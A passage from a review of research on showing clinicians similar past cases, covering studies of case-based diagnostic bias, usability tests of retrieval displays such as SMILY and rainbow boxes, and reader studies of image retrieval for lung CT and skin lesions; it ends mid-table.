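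Recognition of this kind is also fast. When Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues timed people at different levels of expertise as they diagnosed skin slides, correct answers came faster with expertise and errors came much more slowly. Carelessness or haste therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the errors. The researchers thought the pattern fitted rapid recognition, in which doctors make mistakes by confusing a slide with a similar one they have seen before.

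### When the resemblance is irrelevant

In *Influence of a single example on subsequent electrocardiogram interpretation*, Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999) used earlier cases that suggested the wrong diagnosis, whereas those in the dermatology experiments suggested the right one. They taught 41 medical students and 27 family medicine residents to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and attached a short patient description to each one.

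In an example Norman gives, half the residents first saw a heart attack affecting the front of the heart in a 55-year-old banker, and the other half saw it in an 80-year-old woman. At the test, all of them saw the same new ECG and description, of a 55-year-old banker whose correct diagnosis was left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring. Residents who had not seen a similar patient earlier got 46% of such ECGs right, compared with 23% for those who had.

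The experimenters chose patients' age, sex and occupation to be uninformative for reading these ECGs, yet doctors' accuracy halved when those details resembled an earlier patient's. Accuracy was only 46% without the resemblance because the experimenters had also chosen ambiguous ECGs with two plausible diagnoses. The experiment therefore measured the effect of an earlier case where doctors are easiest to sway, and the effect would presumably be smaller with a clear recording. Medical students were equally accurate with and without the similar earlier patient.

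The residents probably could not have reported what had misled them. Norman, Young and Brooks (2007) cite evidence that people are unlikely to be able to detect this process by introspection, so asking clinicians whether a past case influenced them is a weak way to find out. They also report that an early hypothesis based on resemblance can change how a clinician interprets critical findings. Eva describes experiments in which suggesting a diagnosis to clinicians made them less likely to notice features that favoured other diagnoses, and made them give less weight to those they did notice. A misleading resemblance can therefore lead a clinician to miss or discount the evidence needed to reject it.

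### Availability bias and reflection

Availability bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely a diagnosis is because it comes easily to mind. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, Mamede and colleagues (2010) tested whether recent cases could cause it among internal medicine residents in Rotterdam, 18 in their first year and 18 in their second. The residents first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then diagnosed eight different cases by first impression. Four of these had findings similar to those of an earlier case but a different correct diagnosis. Finally, the residents reanalysed the findings of those four cases in a structured way, which the researchers call reflection. Each set of four cases was scored out of 4.

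| Residents | Other cases, first impression | Similar cases, first impression | Similar cases, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

Second-year residents did worse on the cases that resembled earlier ones, earning 39% of the possible score compared with 55% on the others. They also gave the earlier case's diagnosis twice as often when they had seen that case as when they had not (1.44 times per resident, compared with 0.72). First-year residents, by contrast, scored higher on the similar cases. Both differences were only modestly significant (P = 0.03 and P = 0.046), and with 18 residents in each year, chance could account for much of either.

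The ECG experiment also found that an earlier case misled only the more experienced group. One explanation is that doctors rely more on remembered cases as they gain experience, and two dermatology experiments are consistent with this. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that 12 preclinical students improved when they relied on resemblance, whereas residents in an earlier experiment had improved when they analysed features. Each group seems to have gained from the strategy it used less. The more experienced participants were residents, so these results don't establish how consultants with decades of cases would fare.

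Reflection brought the second-year residents most of the way back to their score on the other cases, but it may not have done so by removing the bias. First-year residents, who had shown no bias, improved too. The residents reflected only on the similar cases, and always after a first attempt, so a second look might have raised their score on any case. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* raises a similar doubt about another of Mamede's experiments, whose benefit could have come from the extra time. In an editorial quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), the physicians Steven Pauker and John Wong pointed out that doctors can reflect on only some of their cases, and that nobody had established how to identify the ones where ease of recall causes bias. Users of similar-case support would likewise need to know which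 resemblances to distrust before spending extra time on them.

### A failed replication and a more successful one

A later experiment, reported in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, used Mamede's method with more than three times as many participants (117 internal medicine residents at several centres) and found no significant bias from the earlier cases. The researchers had planned to study how long biased diagnoses take, but instead compared the times for all correct and all incorrect diagnoses. Correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and incorrect ones 129, which gives little support to the idea that doctors err because they hurry.

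In an exploratory analysis of the same experiment, residents took 115 seconds when they wrongly gave the earlier case's diagnosis, the same as when they answered correctly, and 136 seconds when they made other errors. The difference between the two kinds of error was not statistically significant (P = 0.082). If it is real, a false match comes to mind as readily as a true one, and clinicians could not use their own hesitation as a warning.

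The bias did appear among 91 second-year residents at eight teaching hospitals in Brazil. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues first had each resident work through a set of cases, either of chronic diarrhoea or of jaundice, comparing the alternative diagnoses and receiving feedback. A week later they showed the residents a case of inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, then tested them on cases that resembled one of these diseases but had different causes. According to a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, residents without the relevant training were twice as likely to wrongly repeat the earlier case's diagnosis, and their accuracy was 40% lower than that of the trained residents.

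This protection came from knowing how the diseases differ rather than from reflection. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes an experiment on dengue fever by Li and colleagues, in which availability bias caused wrong diagnoses that reflection did not always correct. A single earlier case can evidently mislead doctors, but the effect ranges from a halving of accuracy to nothing measurable. The size of the effect probably depends partly on how ambiguous the case is and how well the doctor knows the competing diseases.

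### Using both resemblance and features

If resemblance helps in some cases and harms in others, a teacher might tell students to ignore it and work from the features. Ark (2005), in *The pedagogical value of adopting multifaceted approaches to diagnostic reasoning*, reports an experiment, run with Lee Brooks and Kevin Eva, that compared this advice with the alternatives. They taught 48 psychology undergraduates with no ECG experience to recognise ten diagnostic categories, using four examples of each. The students then practised with feedback under one of four sets of instructions (12 students per set) and took a test of 20 ECGs, half of which they had seen in training.

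Four groups diagnosed ECGs under different instructions. The first was told to diagnose by resemblance to earlier ECGs, and the second to list every feature it could see before naming a diagnosis. The third received both instructions, with a warning that resemblance alone can cause errors. The fourth listed features and was told only that some of the practice ECGs came from the training book, which hinted that resemblance might be useful. The first group later repeated the test, this time listing features and revising its answers.

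| Instruction | ECGs seen before | New ECGs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance only | 48.3% | 34.2% | 41.3% |
| Features first | 48.3% | 35.8% | 42.1% |
| Both, stated openly | 67.5% | 45.0% | 56.3% |
| Features, with a hint about resemblance | 64.2% | 42.5% | 53.3% |
| Resemblance, then features on a second pass | 58.3% | 42.5% | 50.4% |

Combining the two strategies raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points over either one alone, and accuracy improved on both new and familiar ECGs. Students who listed features first reported an average of 2.21 features per ECG that were not there, compared with 0.87 for students explicitly told to use both strategies. All the groups found about the same number of features that indicated the correct diagnosis. This suggests the combination helped because a tentative diagnosis kept beginners from reporting features that were not there, although such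 a diagnosis can also make a clinician overlook evidence against it.

The groups were small, and Ark tested the differences between them against variation in individual answers rather than between people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. In a follow-up with another 48 undergraduates, those told to use both strategies got 71% right, while those told to do whatever came naturally got 61%. Norman mentions a similar gain of about 10% among medical students who diagnosed skin conditions by pattern recognition and then checked systematically.

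Half of Ark's test ECGs were exact repeats, for which trusting familiarity gave the right answer. None was designed to mislead, as the banker's ECG was. The experiment is good evidence that beginners should use resemblance and check it, but it did not test whether the check catches a misleading resemblance. One of Eva's own experiments offers some indirect evidence that it might. Telling people to list the evidence in a case removed the bias caused by a suggested diagnosis, provided they did so close to the moment of judgement.

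### From a case in memory to a case on the screen

All these experiments concern remembered cases. Similar-case support shows the cases on screen, which could either strengthen their influence on the diagnosis or make that influence easier to resist.

Displayed cases could sway a clinician more than remembered ones, because she no longer has to recall anything. A single earlier patient misled Hatala's residents, even with no label in view during the test. A display may show four cases with the same diagnosis printed under each. The clinician may treat them as four separate pieces of evidence, even though one search with one measure of similarity produced them all. She may also assume that the software found a resemblance that matters, when the cases could share only something as irrelevant as the banker's job, such as a stain used by the same laboratory.

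On the other hand, a clinician can compare borders and colours in two photographs side by side more easily than she can inspect a remembered case, which is vague and often unconscious. Ark's follow-up gives some reason to expect this to help. Half the students learned easily confused heart conditions by comparing examples of each, and the rest learned one condition at a time. The first group got 71% right and the second 61%. Students who both learned by comparison and received the combined instructions got 78%. The comparison lessons took about ten minutes longer, which may explain part of the gain. The students were also being taught, with an experimenter on hand to give hints, whereas a clinician using a display has to find the differences herself.

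Comparison also requires cases with different diagnoses. Five melanomas beside the patient's lesion show how much melanomas vary, but not how they differ from a harmless mole. A neutral display, with one case per diagnosis, resembles Ark's comparison lessons much more closely.

The banker experiment is relevant to deciding what else to show with each past case. Developers might add the patient's age, sex and history to help clinicians judge whether the case is comparable. Those details can be informative, since age affects the likelihood of many diseases, but they also give clinicians more ways to find a resemblance unrelated to the diagnosis.

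## Interviews and usability tests of how similar cases are shown

A clinician who sees only five labelled photographs of similar cases can't tell why the software chose those five, whether the fifth is nearly as close a match as the first, or whether the archive contains any case of the disease she suspects. Researchers who design these displays have asked clinicians what else they want to see, usually by having a small group try a working program or comment on a drawing of one.

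### Common displays and what a user can check

The simplest display is a ranked grid of thumbnails, with a diagnosis for each and the closest match at the top left. Sadeghi, Chilana and Atkins (2018) used a grid of 15 skin images in *How Users Perceive Content-Based Image Retrieval for Identifying Skin Images*. Other systems let the user mark part of an image, such as one gland in a tissue sample, and search with that part alone. A side-by-side comparison sets the current patient next to one past patient, often in a table with a row for each feature. A distance map shows past patients as dots around the current patient, with the most similar nearest the centre. A chart of shared characteristics shows which past patients match the current one on features such as tumour stage or age range.

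| Display | Why this case? | How far away? | What differs? | Which diagnoses are missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked grid | Not shown | Order only | User compares by eye | Not shown |
| Search from a marked region | Partly, since the match concerns that region | Order only | User compares by eye | Not shown |
| Side-by-side table | Shared features, but seldom their weights | Only if it includes a score | Listed, for recorded features | Not shown |
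| Distance map | Not shown | Shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Chart of shared characteristics | Partly | Sometimes | Partly | Not shown |

Sadeghi and colleagues asked 16 graduate students with no expertise in dermatology to sort magnified photographs of skin lesions into four diagnoses after a ten-minute tutorial. Each student classified 20 images unaided and 20 with a grid of similar archived images. Overall accuracy rose from 51.6% to 60.9% with the grid, but correct answers for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, fell from 29 out of 80 to 19 out of 80, a change that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the archive held too few of these growths to supply good matches. The students could not have known this from the grid, where a shortage of archived keratoses looks the same as evidence against keratosis. A list of the number of archived cases for each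 diagnosis might have warned them.

### Refining a search in SMILY

Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, describe SMILY, a search tool that a Google team designed with three pathologists over several months. The pathologists wanted to see the closest images from several diagnoses so that they would be less likely to miss an alternative. A neutral display meets much the same need, and later experiments test such displays with clinicians. The pathologists also wanted to control what counted as similar, because a feature such as inflammation might matter at one moment and be a distraction the next. SMILY lets them do this after the first search. Spada and colleagues found no radiology system that let clinicians do it when submitting a query.

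That first search produces a grid of about 15 neighbours per page, based on embeddings of 128 numbers. The pathologist can then refine the results by region, example or concept.

To refine the search by region, the clinician draws a box around the part of the image that matters, such as a small gland beside a large area of irrelevant tissue. The software uses the cropped image as a new query and searches only archived crops of similar size. The network accepts only images of certain proportions, so if she draws a long, thin box, a red outline marks the area the network will process.

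Refinement by example is for patterns that spread across the whole image and so can't be isolated by drawing a box. The pathologist picks search results that show the pattern well, and the software searches with the average of their embeddings, leaving out the embedding of her own patient's image. The designers chose this method because pathologists found the results easier to interpret when they stayed close to the chosen examples.

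Refinement by concept uses sliders with names such as "fused glands". Glands that have merged help to distinguish grade 3 from grade 4 prostate cancer, a distinction that can affect treatment. To build the sliders, two pathologists marked which of 100 images contained each concept. A simple classifier then found the flat boundary in the embedding space that best separated images with the concept from images without it. The direction at right angles to that boundary, *V*, is the direction in which the concept increases. If *q* is the query's embedding and *s* is the slider setting, the software searches with a shifted query:

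*q*′ = *q* + *sV*

In a two-number example, if *q* = (3, 1), *V* = (0, 2) and *s* = 0.5, the new query is (3, 2). There may be no patient's image at that point, so the search finds past cases that resemble what this tissue might look like with more fused glands. Twenty labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set. Moving a slider the other way confused pathologists at first, because they expected separate glands and sometimes got tissue with no glands. The designers therefore trained the classifier to contrast the concept with its opposite.

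SMILY also lets pathologists restrict the results to the diagnoses they want to compare and see several variants of each. A small chart, coloured by diagnosis, shows how far each result is from the query.

To check that refinement worked, Cai and colleagues asked pathologists to rate how strongly the desired feature appeared in two sets of results, without telling them which set was refined. On a seven-point scale, refining by region raised the average rating from 2.8 to 5.3, refining by example from 2.8 to 4.6, and refining by concept from 2.6 to 5.4. The sliders worked well but sometimes changed more than the named concept. Another pathologist, asked to identify each concept from the images alone, recognised most of them but named three other features in addition to fused glands when shown the images for that concept. At its maximum, the fused-glands slider also returned some harmless connective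 tissue with small dots that look like heavily fused glands.

### What the pathologists thought of SMILY

Twelve pathologists, averaging about ten years' experience after training, compared SMILY with an ordinary ranked grid. Each assessed six prostate images, three with each interface. Cai and colleagues chose images that pathologists had previously disagreed on: two on the border between grades, two with an irrelevant feature larger than the relevant one, and two with mixed patterns. The pathologists answered questions on seven-point scales and gave interviews afterwards.

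| Average rating, out of 7 | Ranked grid | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the examples for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust in its benevolence | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Willingness to keep using it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All these differences were statistically significant. All twelve participants preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally". They also spent less time leafing through results with SMILY, usually staying on the first page and refining the search, whereas with the grid they looked through several pages to find relevant images.

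Neither accuracy nor confidence differed significantly between the interfaces. Participants made only 36 diagnoses with each interface, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. The study also used disputed images, which makes it less certain which answers were right. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial. Both interfaces showed similar cases, so the study doesn't indicate whether either is better than showing none.

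The largest gain was in benevolence, meaning how far the system seems to act in the user's interest. Cai and colleagues suggest that pathologists rated SMILY higher on this because it adapted to what they cared about, although refinement doesn't change the neural network itself. A pathologist may trust SMILY more because it finds more relevant images or because she enjoys being in control. Only the first reason would justify relying on the results, and the ratings don't show which one applies.

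### Using refinement to test the search

The interviews and screen recordings showed pathologists using the tools in a way the designers had not built them for. When a search returned something unexpected, pathologists wondered whether they or the software had made a mistake. One saw many results labelled prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, abnormal cells that may precede cancer, and began to doubt their own reading of the slide.

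When a search returned surprising results, pathologists guessed which part of the image had caused them, removed it and searched again. If the surprising results disappear when a pathologist crops out one gland, that gland was probably responsible. She can then consider whether it matters for the diagnosis, which the software cannot determine. If the results persist, she has reason to look again for something she missed. A clinician shown a fixed grid of similar cases cannot run this test and can only accept or ignore them. Some pathologists later began removing troublesome areas before their first search, which saves time but removes the chance that an unexpected result will reveal something they missed.

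The same tools can strengthen a mistaken belief. Pathologists told Cai and colleagues that they felt reassured when each refinement brought up more images from the diagnosis they suspected. With refinement by example, this reassurance can be circular. If a pathologist suspects grade 4 cancer and picks two grade 4 images as examples, the software searches near the average of those two and ignores her patient's image. It will therefore tend to find more grade 4 cancers whatever her patient has. A slider keeps the patient's image in the calculation, but a large enough shift can outweigh it. One pathologist worried about this and asked how much of the result reflected the user's own interpretation.

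Cai and colleagues identify this danger as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. They saw no sign that it had harmed decisions, but 36 diagnoses per interface is weak evidence that it does not. They suggest that the tool point out refinements the user has not tried and alert her when a refinement increases the evidence for a different diagnosis. She could also steer the search toward that other diagnosis and compare how far each search has to move from her patient's original image.

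Checking takes more effort with some tools than with others. A round of refinement by example took a median of 86 seconds, partly because pathologists had to choose the images and then judge whether the results had improved. A round with the concept sliders took 15 seconds. Busy laboratories are more likely to keep using quick tests, but sliders exist only for concepts that someone labelled in advance.

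### Distance and shared characteristics in breast cancer

Choosing a treatment depends on many facts about a patient, and images don't show most of them. In *Intelligence artificielle explicable pour le cancer du sein*, Lamy (2020) presents a display for breast cancer that he and four colleagues first published in 2019. The display uses records of characteristics such as age, tumour size and tumour stage. Lamy notes that treatment meetings allow about three minutes per patient, while an explanation by similar cases might involve 5 to 50 past records, which his display condenses into two pictures.

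The first is a distance map, which shows the new patient at the centre of a target and each past patient as a dot coloured by the treatment given. A flat picture generally cannot preserve every distance among patients who differ in many ways, so the software keeps each dot's distance from the centre exact and adjusts only its angle to match the distances between past patients as closely as it can. A clinician can rely on a dot's distance from the centre, but two dots side by side may represent quite different patients.

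Lamy points out that this kind of map doesn't show how the patients are similar. His second picture, which he calls rainbow boxes, does. Each patient has a column, which is wider for patients more similar to the new one. Each box represents a shared characteristic, such as an age between 48 and 63, and extends across the columns of the patients who have it. The more a characteristic helps to distinguish the treatments among the retrieved patients, the taller its box. If the new patient has the characteristic, the box is a blend of the treatment colours of the patients who share it; otherwise, it is grey. The dominant colour indicates the suggested treatment.

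Lamy treats each box as an argument that the clinician can reject. If the largest box in favour of radiotherapy depends on a characteristic that the clinician considers irrelevant, she can discount that box and choose another treatment. In the ECG experiment, the residents who were misled by a banker's age and occupation had no such list of resemblances to inspect.

But some of these arguments may be coincidences. If four of seven retrieved patients had one treatment and three had another, a characteristic that four of the seven have by chance will match the first treatment perfectly once in 35 times. Medical records contain many characteristics, and the software selects those that best distinguish the treatments, so a tall box may reflect only chance. Lamy cautions that patterns among the retrieved patients may not hold for patients in general. The display also shows only the two most common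 treatments among the retrieved patients, so it omits a third even if that treatment suited the patient most similar to the current one.

Lamy and colleagues first tested whether the boxes preserve the information in the neighbours. They wrote a program that picks the dominant colour, and it was about as accurate as an ordinary vote among neighbours on public datasets of 683, 830 and 286 patients. Two datasets concern whether a tumour is malignant and the third whether cancer returns, so the test did not cover the choice of treatment. The program's accuracy also does not show that a clinician with three minutes would read the boxes correctly.

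They then showed the display to 11 clinicians, who rated its usefulness at 3.7 out of 5 on average, with a lowest rating of 2.5. The clinicians found it very useful for complex patients for whom guidelines give no clear recommendation. They also noticed that some retrieved patients were rather different from the new one, which Lamy attributes to a shortage of cases. A ranked grid could have hidden that problem. The test showed that these 11 clinicians found the idea promising, and it exposed practical difficulties such as the need for training, but it did not measure whether the display improved treatment choices.

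Lamy's slides also report an earlier test in which 22 doctors used rainbow boxes to compare drugs. The boxes changed a doctor's opinion of a drug in 32% of cases, but we can't tell from this figure how many of the new opinions were better. This uncertainty is more serious for breast cancer, because the colours represent what earlier doctors prescribed. As Lamy acknowledges, those treatments weren't necessarily the best ones, so a clinician could follow every argument in the display and still repeat an old mistake.

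*Hierarchical visual case-based reasoning for supporting breast cancer therapy* extends the method because clinicians needed more detail than four broad categories such as surgery and chemotherapy. Clinicians first choose a category and then an exact treatment, such as a lumpectomy, which removes the tumour but not the whole breast. This divides the same archive among more options, so each option is likely to have fewer past patients.

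### Tables and maps for tumour boards and rare diseases

Molecular tumour boards, groups of specialists who recommend cancer treatments partly from a tumour's genetic changes, also draw on experience with similar patients. In *Prototypical Visualization of Patient Similarities in cBioPortal to Enhance Decision-Making* (2025), Bossenz, Manuilova and colleagues designed three displays for these boards, extending a platform for viewing cancer data. The first is a table that ranks past patients by similarity, scored from 0 to 100. Selecting a past patient opens a side-by-side comparison of the genetic changes that patient does and does not share with the current one, along with the treatment recommended for the past patient. The second display is a network in which thicker lines join more similar patients, and the third is a radar plot that works like Lamy's distance map.

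Five experts, including heads of tumour boards, commented on the drawings and rated them out of 5. Bossenz and colleagues report a strong preference for tables, yet the radar plot scored higher than the table for usability (4.7 against 4.0) and transparency (4.5 against 3.8), and the two tied at 4.2 for comprehensibility. The interviews help explain the conflict, because the experts admired how the radar plot handled complex data but thought it was hard to read for clinicians who did not know the format. With only five experts, a one-point change in one person's rating moves an average by 0.2.

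The drawings had no algorithm behind them and the similarity scores were hypothetical, so the experts could judge whether a display was clear but not whether the neighbours it showed were good matches. They asked to see which factors went into the score and how much each one counted. Bossenz and colleagues mention letting clinicians set those weights themselves as an alternative.

Schaaf, Sedlmayr and colleagues, in *Visualization of Similar Patients in a Clinical Decision Support System*, found a similar wish in a focus group on rare diseases. Six physicians and eleven medical informatics researchers gave ten displays importance ratings out of 5. A table comparing individual patients rated highest, at 4.35. A menu for choosing which characteristics count and a chart of measurements over time both received 4.17. A treemap, which shows more similar patients as larger rectangles, received 2.75,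 and one complaint was that it did not make clear how the patients were similar. In both studies, people wanted to see the characteristics behind a score more than another display of the score. However, physicians were a minority in the focus group, and nobody used any of the displays to diagnose a patient.

### Why preference and trust are not enough

People may dislike a display because it raises doubts. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson tested this kind of display outside medicine. They showed 89 participants predictions of whether a person leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Most participants were well educated and had a background in science or technology. Each prediction came with the most similar past case in one of four forms: alone, with a table of similarities and differences, with the same comparison in words, or with a counterexample, the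 most similar case on the other side of the limit. Participants rated how good and how convincing the explanation was, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions.

The counterexample lowered the ratings. On a five-point scale, it scored about 0.3 to 0.4 points below the table of similarities on all three questions. It also scored below the single case on convincingness and trust. Gates and colleagues had expected the counterexample to help people judge how far the similar case applied, but they describe its effect as detrimental.

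But Gates and colleagues had chosen the cases so that about half the system's predictions were wrong, without telling participants which. A good display should have made those predictions less convincing, so the lower ratings could mean either that the counterexample confused people or that it made them properly cautious. The experiment cannot distinguish the two, because participants never gave their own verdict on whether the drinker was over the limit. Gates and colleagues did find that wrong predictions affected all three ratings, probably by lowering them, though they do not claim that the ratings fell. They also describe earlier work by Doyle and colleagues, in which counterexamples made little difference overall but helped when people thought the recommendation was wrong, which is when a clinician deciding whether to override it most needs help.

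In the skin experiment, the grid raised students' confidence in their correct answers from 71.6% to 78.2%, and in their wrong answers from 67.2% to 69.7%. The gap between the two nearly doubled, so confidence became a somewhat better guide to accuracy, but students were still almost 70% confident when they were wrong. Their stated trust did not change significantly, but this was an odd comparison between trust in the grid and the trust that 11 of the students had placed in their own earlier image searches.

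These studies did not record users' answers both before and after the similar cases appeared, so they cannot measure over-reliance or under-reliance. A user may override a system she says she trusts, or follow one she distrusts because she is short of time. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies and noted that most work measures understanding, trust and performance. They excluded 18 papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, and would probably have excluded the skin experiment for the same reason.

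Accuracy figures don't record why a clinician rejected a neighbour. In the SMILY interviews, pathologists said that some neighbours matched the query in an irrelevant feature and others bore no resemblance that they could see. The first problem calls for a way to change the search and the second for an explanation of the match, and the designers could not have told from a fall in accuracy which to build.

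Interviews are less useful for finding influences that clinicians don't notice, which may include both remembered cases and those on the screen. A pathologist can describe a similar case she rejected but may be unaware that another changed how she read the slide. Logs like those Cai and colleagues kept help a little, because they record what she searched for next regardless of what she remembers about her reasons.

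## Reader studies of accuracy with and without similar cases

A reader study can test whether similar cases make clinicians more accurate. Usually, the same clinicians diagnose images first without retrieved cases and later with them. Most reader studies of similar cases concern interstitial lung disease, a group of more than 200 mostly rare disorders that inflame or scar the lungs and often look alike on CT.

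In an early trial, published by Aisen and colleagues in 2003, eleven physicians diagnosed lung CT images with and without ASSERT, a system that retrieves similar images. Their accuracy doubled with the system, according to Purdue University's *Content-Based Image Retrieval from large Medical Image Databases*. ASSERT first predicted the patient's disease and then showed the most similar images from that disease only. When the prediction was wrong, every image came from the wrong disease, so the physician saw no case that might have raised doubts about the prediction. The doubling of average accuracy doesn't show how often this happened.

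### One product, three results

Three later studies tested the same product, Similar Patient Search from Siemens Healthineers. The user outlines a patch of abnormal lung on a CT slice. The software computes an embedding of the patch and lists the diseases whose archived patches have the closest embeddings, with pictures of each. Clicking on a disease opens textbook pages on its imaging signs, the diseases it resembles and common pitfalls.

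Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues (2021) reported the largest gains, in *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*. Three final-year medical students and three radiology residents with at least three years' experience read 50 CT scans covering 24 diseases, first alone and then, two months later and in random order, with the system. The students' accuracy rose from 18%, 28% and 44% to 84%, 82% and 90%, and the residents' rose from 56%, 56% and 70% to 94%, 90% and 96%. Readers could name up to three diagnoses and got credit if any was right. The students' average also rose, from 26.0% to 81.3%, on a stricter score that took off points for extra diagnoses, so the lenient scoring doesn't explain the improvement.

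The improvement can't be attributed to the similar images alone, because the readers also had the textbook and a set of clinical filters. Each scan came with a short history giving the patient's age, sex, main symptoms and facts such as smoking. A reader could then filter the list of diseases by tags such as "chronic", "infectious" or smoking status, without comparing any pictures. Nobody read the scans with only the textbook or only the images, so the share of the improvement due to each is unknown.

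In *AI co-pilot*, Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller gain with the same product. Five residents with 6 to 26 months' experience of reading CT scans diagnosed 50 scans, choosing up to three diseases per scan from a list of 85. They averaged 18.4% correct alone and, at least three months later, 33.6% with the system. Average time per scan was 22% longer with the system, rising from 206 to 251 seconds, but only 7% longer in the second half of the set.

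Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Haubold's residents knew only the patient's age and sex. Pogarell and colleagues chose representative scans from patients whose diseases were in the system, while Haubold and colleagues drew their 50 at random from a collection that a chest radiologist had assembled to cover as many complex lung diseases as possible. The product was much the same, so the choice of patients and the information given about them probably mattered a great deal.

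In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025), two residents read 14 scans without the retrieval system and the same 14 with it six weeks later. They were right in 10 of 28 readings without it (35.7%) and 13 of 28 with it (46.4%). All three extra correct answers came from one resident, while the other got 5 of 14 both times. The abstract gives a larger rise, to 53.6%, but that figure comes from 14 different patients, whose scans the residents never read without access to the system.

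Böttcher and colleagues also found that the residents' median time per scan changed little with the system, from 166 to 145 seconds, but they spent less time looking at the patient's own scan (54 seconds instead of 104) and more on research (81 seconds instead of 31). They had seen these scans before, which may explain some of the change. If the system caused it, though, clinicians may have less time to notice that the retrieved cases don't fit.

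### When clinicians can already look things up

Haubold's residents had no access to books or websites when they read alone, and Pogarell and colleagues write that unassisted readers who met an unfamiliar disease had little choice but to guess. Böttcher's residents could consult any source in both sessions, and the researchers suggest this is one reason the residents gained less.

Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, also let readers use the internet and books throughout. Four residents and four fully trained radiologists each read 27 chest CT scans in their usual way and, 9 to 15 months later, 27 different scans with a retrieval system available. The system matched lung patterns such as honeycombing (clusters of small, thick-walled cysts) and listed possible diseases with links to Radiopaedia, an online reference. Its similar cases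 did not yet come with curated diagnoses, so it offered weaker similar-case support than the Siemens product.

The radiologists were only slightly more accurate with the system (46.7% of readings correct) than without it (44.9%). The abstract reports a larger rise as the overall result, from 34.7% to 42.2% (P = 0.083), but the paper's table shows that these figures cover only readings in which the radiologist looked something up.

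That subgroup is misleading because its membership changed. Radiologists looked something up in 95 of 216 readings without the system and in 154 of 214 with it. People tend to look up what they find hard, and the system made searching easier, so they probably began to look up moderately hard scans too. Those scans were easier than the ones already in the looked-up group and harder than the ones left in the other group, so moving them raised the average accuracy of both. The average for scans that were not looked up rose from 52.9% to 58.3%. Both groups could improve by more than five points this way while the total improved by less than two.

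The system did seem to save time, with average reading time falling from 279 to 222 seconds, or by 20%. The published reduction of 31.3% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the extra searching, among other things, but the extra searching would also occur in a hospital that used the system. Some of the saving could also come from practice, since the readings with the system always came last.

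### Images and labels without a textbook

Other researchers tested displays much more like the one that put five labelled photographs beside the dermatologist's own. Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis*, showed eight readers the three most similar CT scans with their diagnoses. The readers diagnosed 80 patients as having one of four lung diseases, once without the similar scans and once with them, two weeks apart. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%, and every reader improved.

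Agreement between the readers also rose, from a kappa of 0.32 to 0.47. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, because readers who see the same past cases can agree on a wrong diagnosis as well as on the right one.

*Supporting Skin Lesion Diagnosis with Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Allegretti, Bolelli and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which five dermatologists classified 100 magnified skin images, first unaided and then with the five most similar images and their labels. The second time, the 100 images were shuffled and turned upside down to make them harder to recognise. Average accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.6%, with individual gains of 2 to 16 percentage points.

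*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia et al., 2023) found a larger effect with a similar design. One experienced dermatologist and eight residents each classified 100 images, then repeated the task after a one-day break with six similar labelled images shown for each. Accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. They mistook 81 harmless or less dangerous lesions for melanoma, down from 171, and missed 14 of 64 melanomas, down from 21.

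With the display, readers' average confidence rose from 3.11 to 3.86 on a five-point scale. It rose from 3.35 to 4.03 for correct answers but only from 2.72 to 2.90 for wrong ones, which suggests that a clinician's doubt would be a somewhat better warning of error than before. However, the averages for wrong answers cover different sets of readings, about 340 without the display and about 136 with it, because the display helped readers correct most of their original mistakes. Most of those 136 were lesions that the reader had also got wrong alone, and confidence on these persistent mistakes could have risen by more or less than the averages suggest.

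A majority vote among the six neighbours was right about 89% of the time, so the average reader would have done better by copying the majority label than by using her own judgement. Of the nine readers, only the dermatologist and one resident beat the vote, by 3 and 4 images out of 100. They had also been the two most accurate readers without help. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that overriding the neighbours improves accuracy mainly for people who are already good at the task.

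### Why the gains differ

| Study | Readers | Cases | Gap | Right alone | Right with system | Time and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 students | 50 lung CTs | 2 months | 30.0% | 85.3% | Time not measured |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 residents | Same 50 | 2 months | 60.7% | 93.3% | Time not measured |
| Haubold and colleagues | 5 residents | 50 lung CTs | 3 to 5 months | 18.4% | 33.6% | Mean time up 22% |
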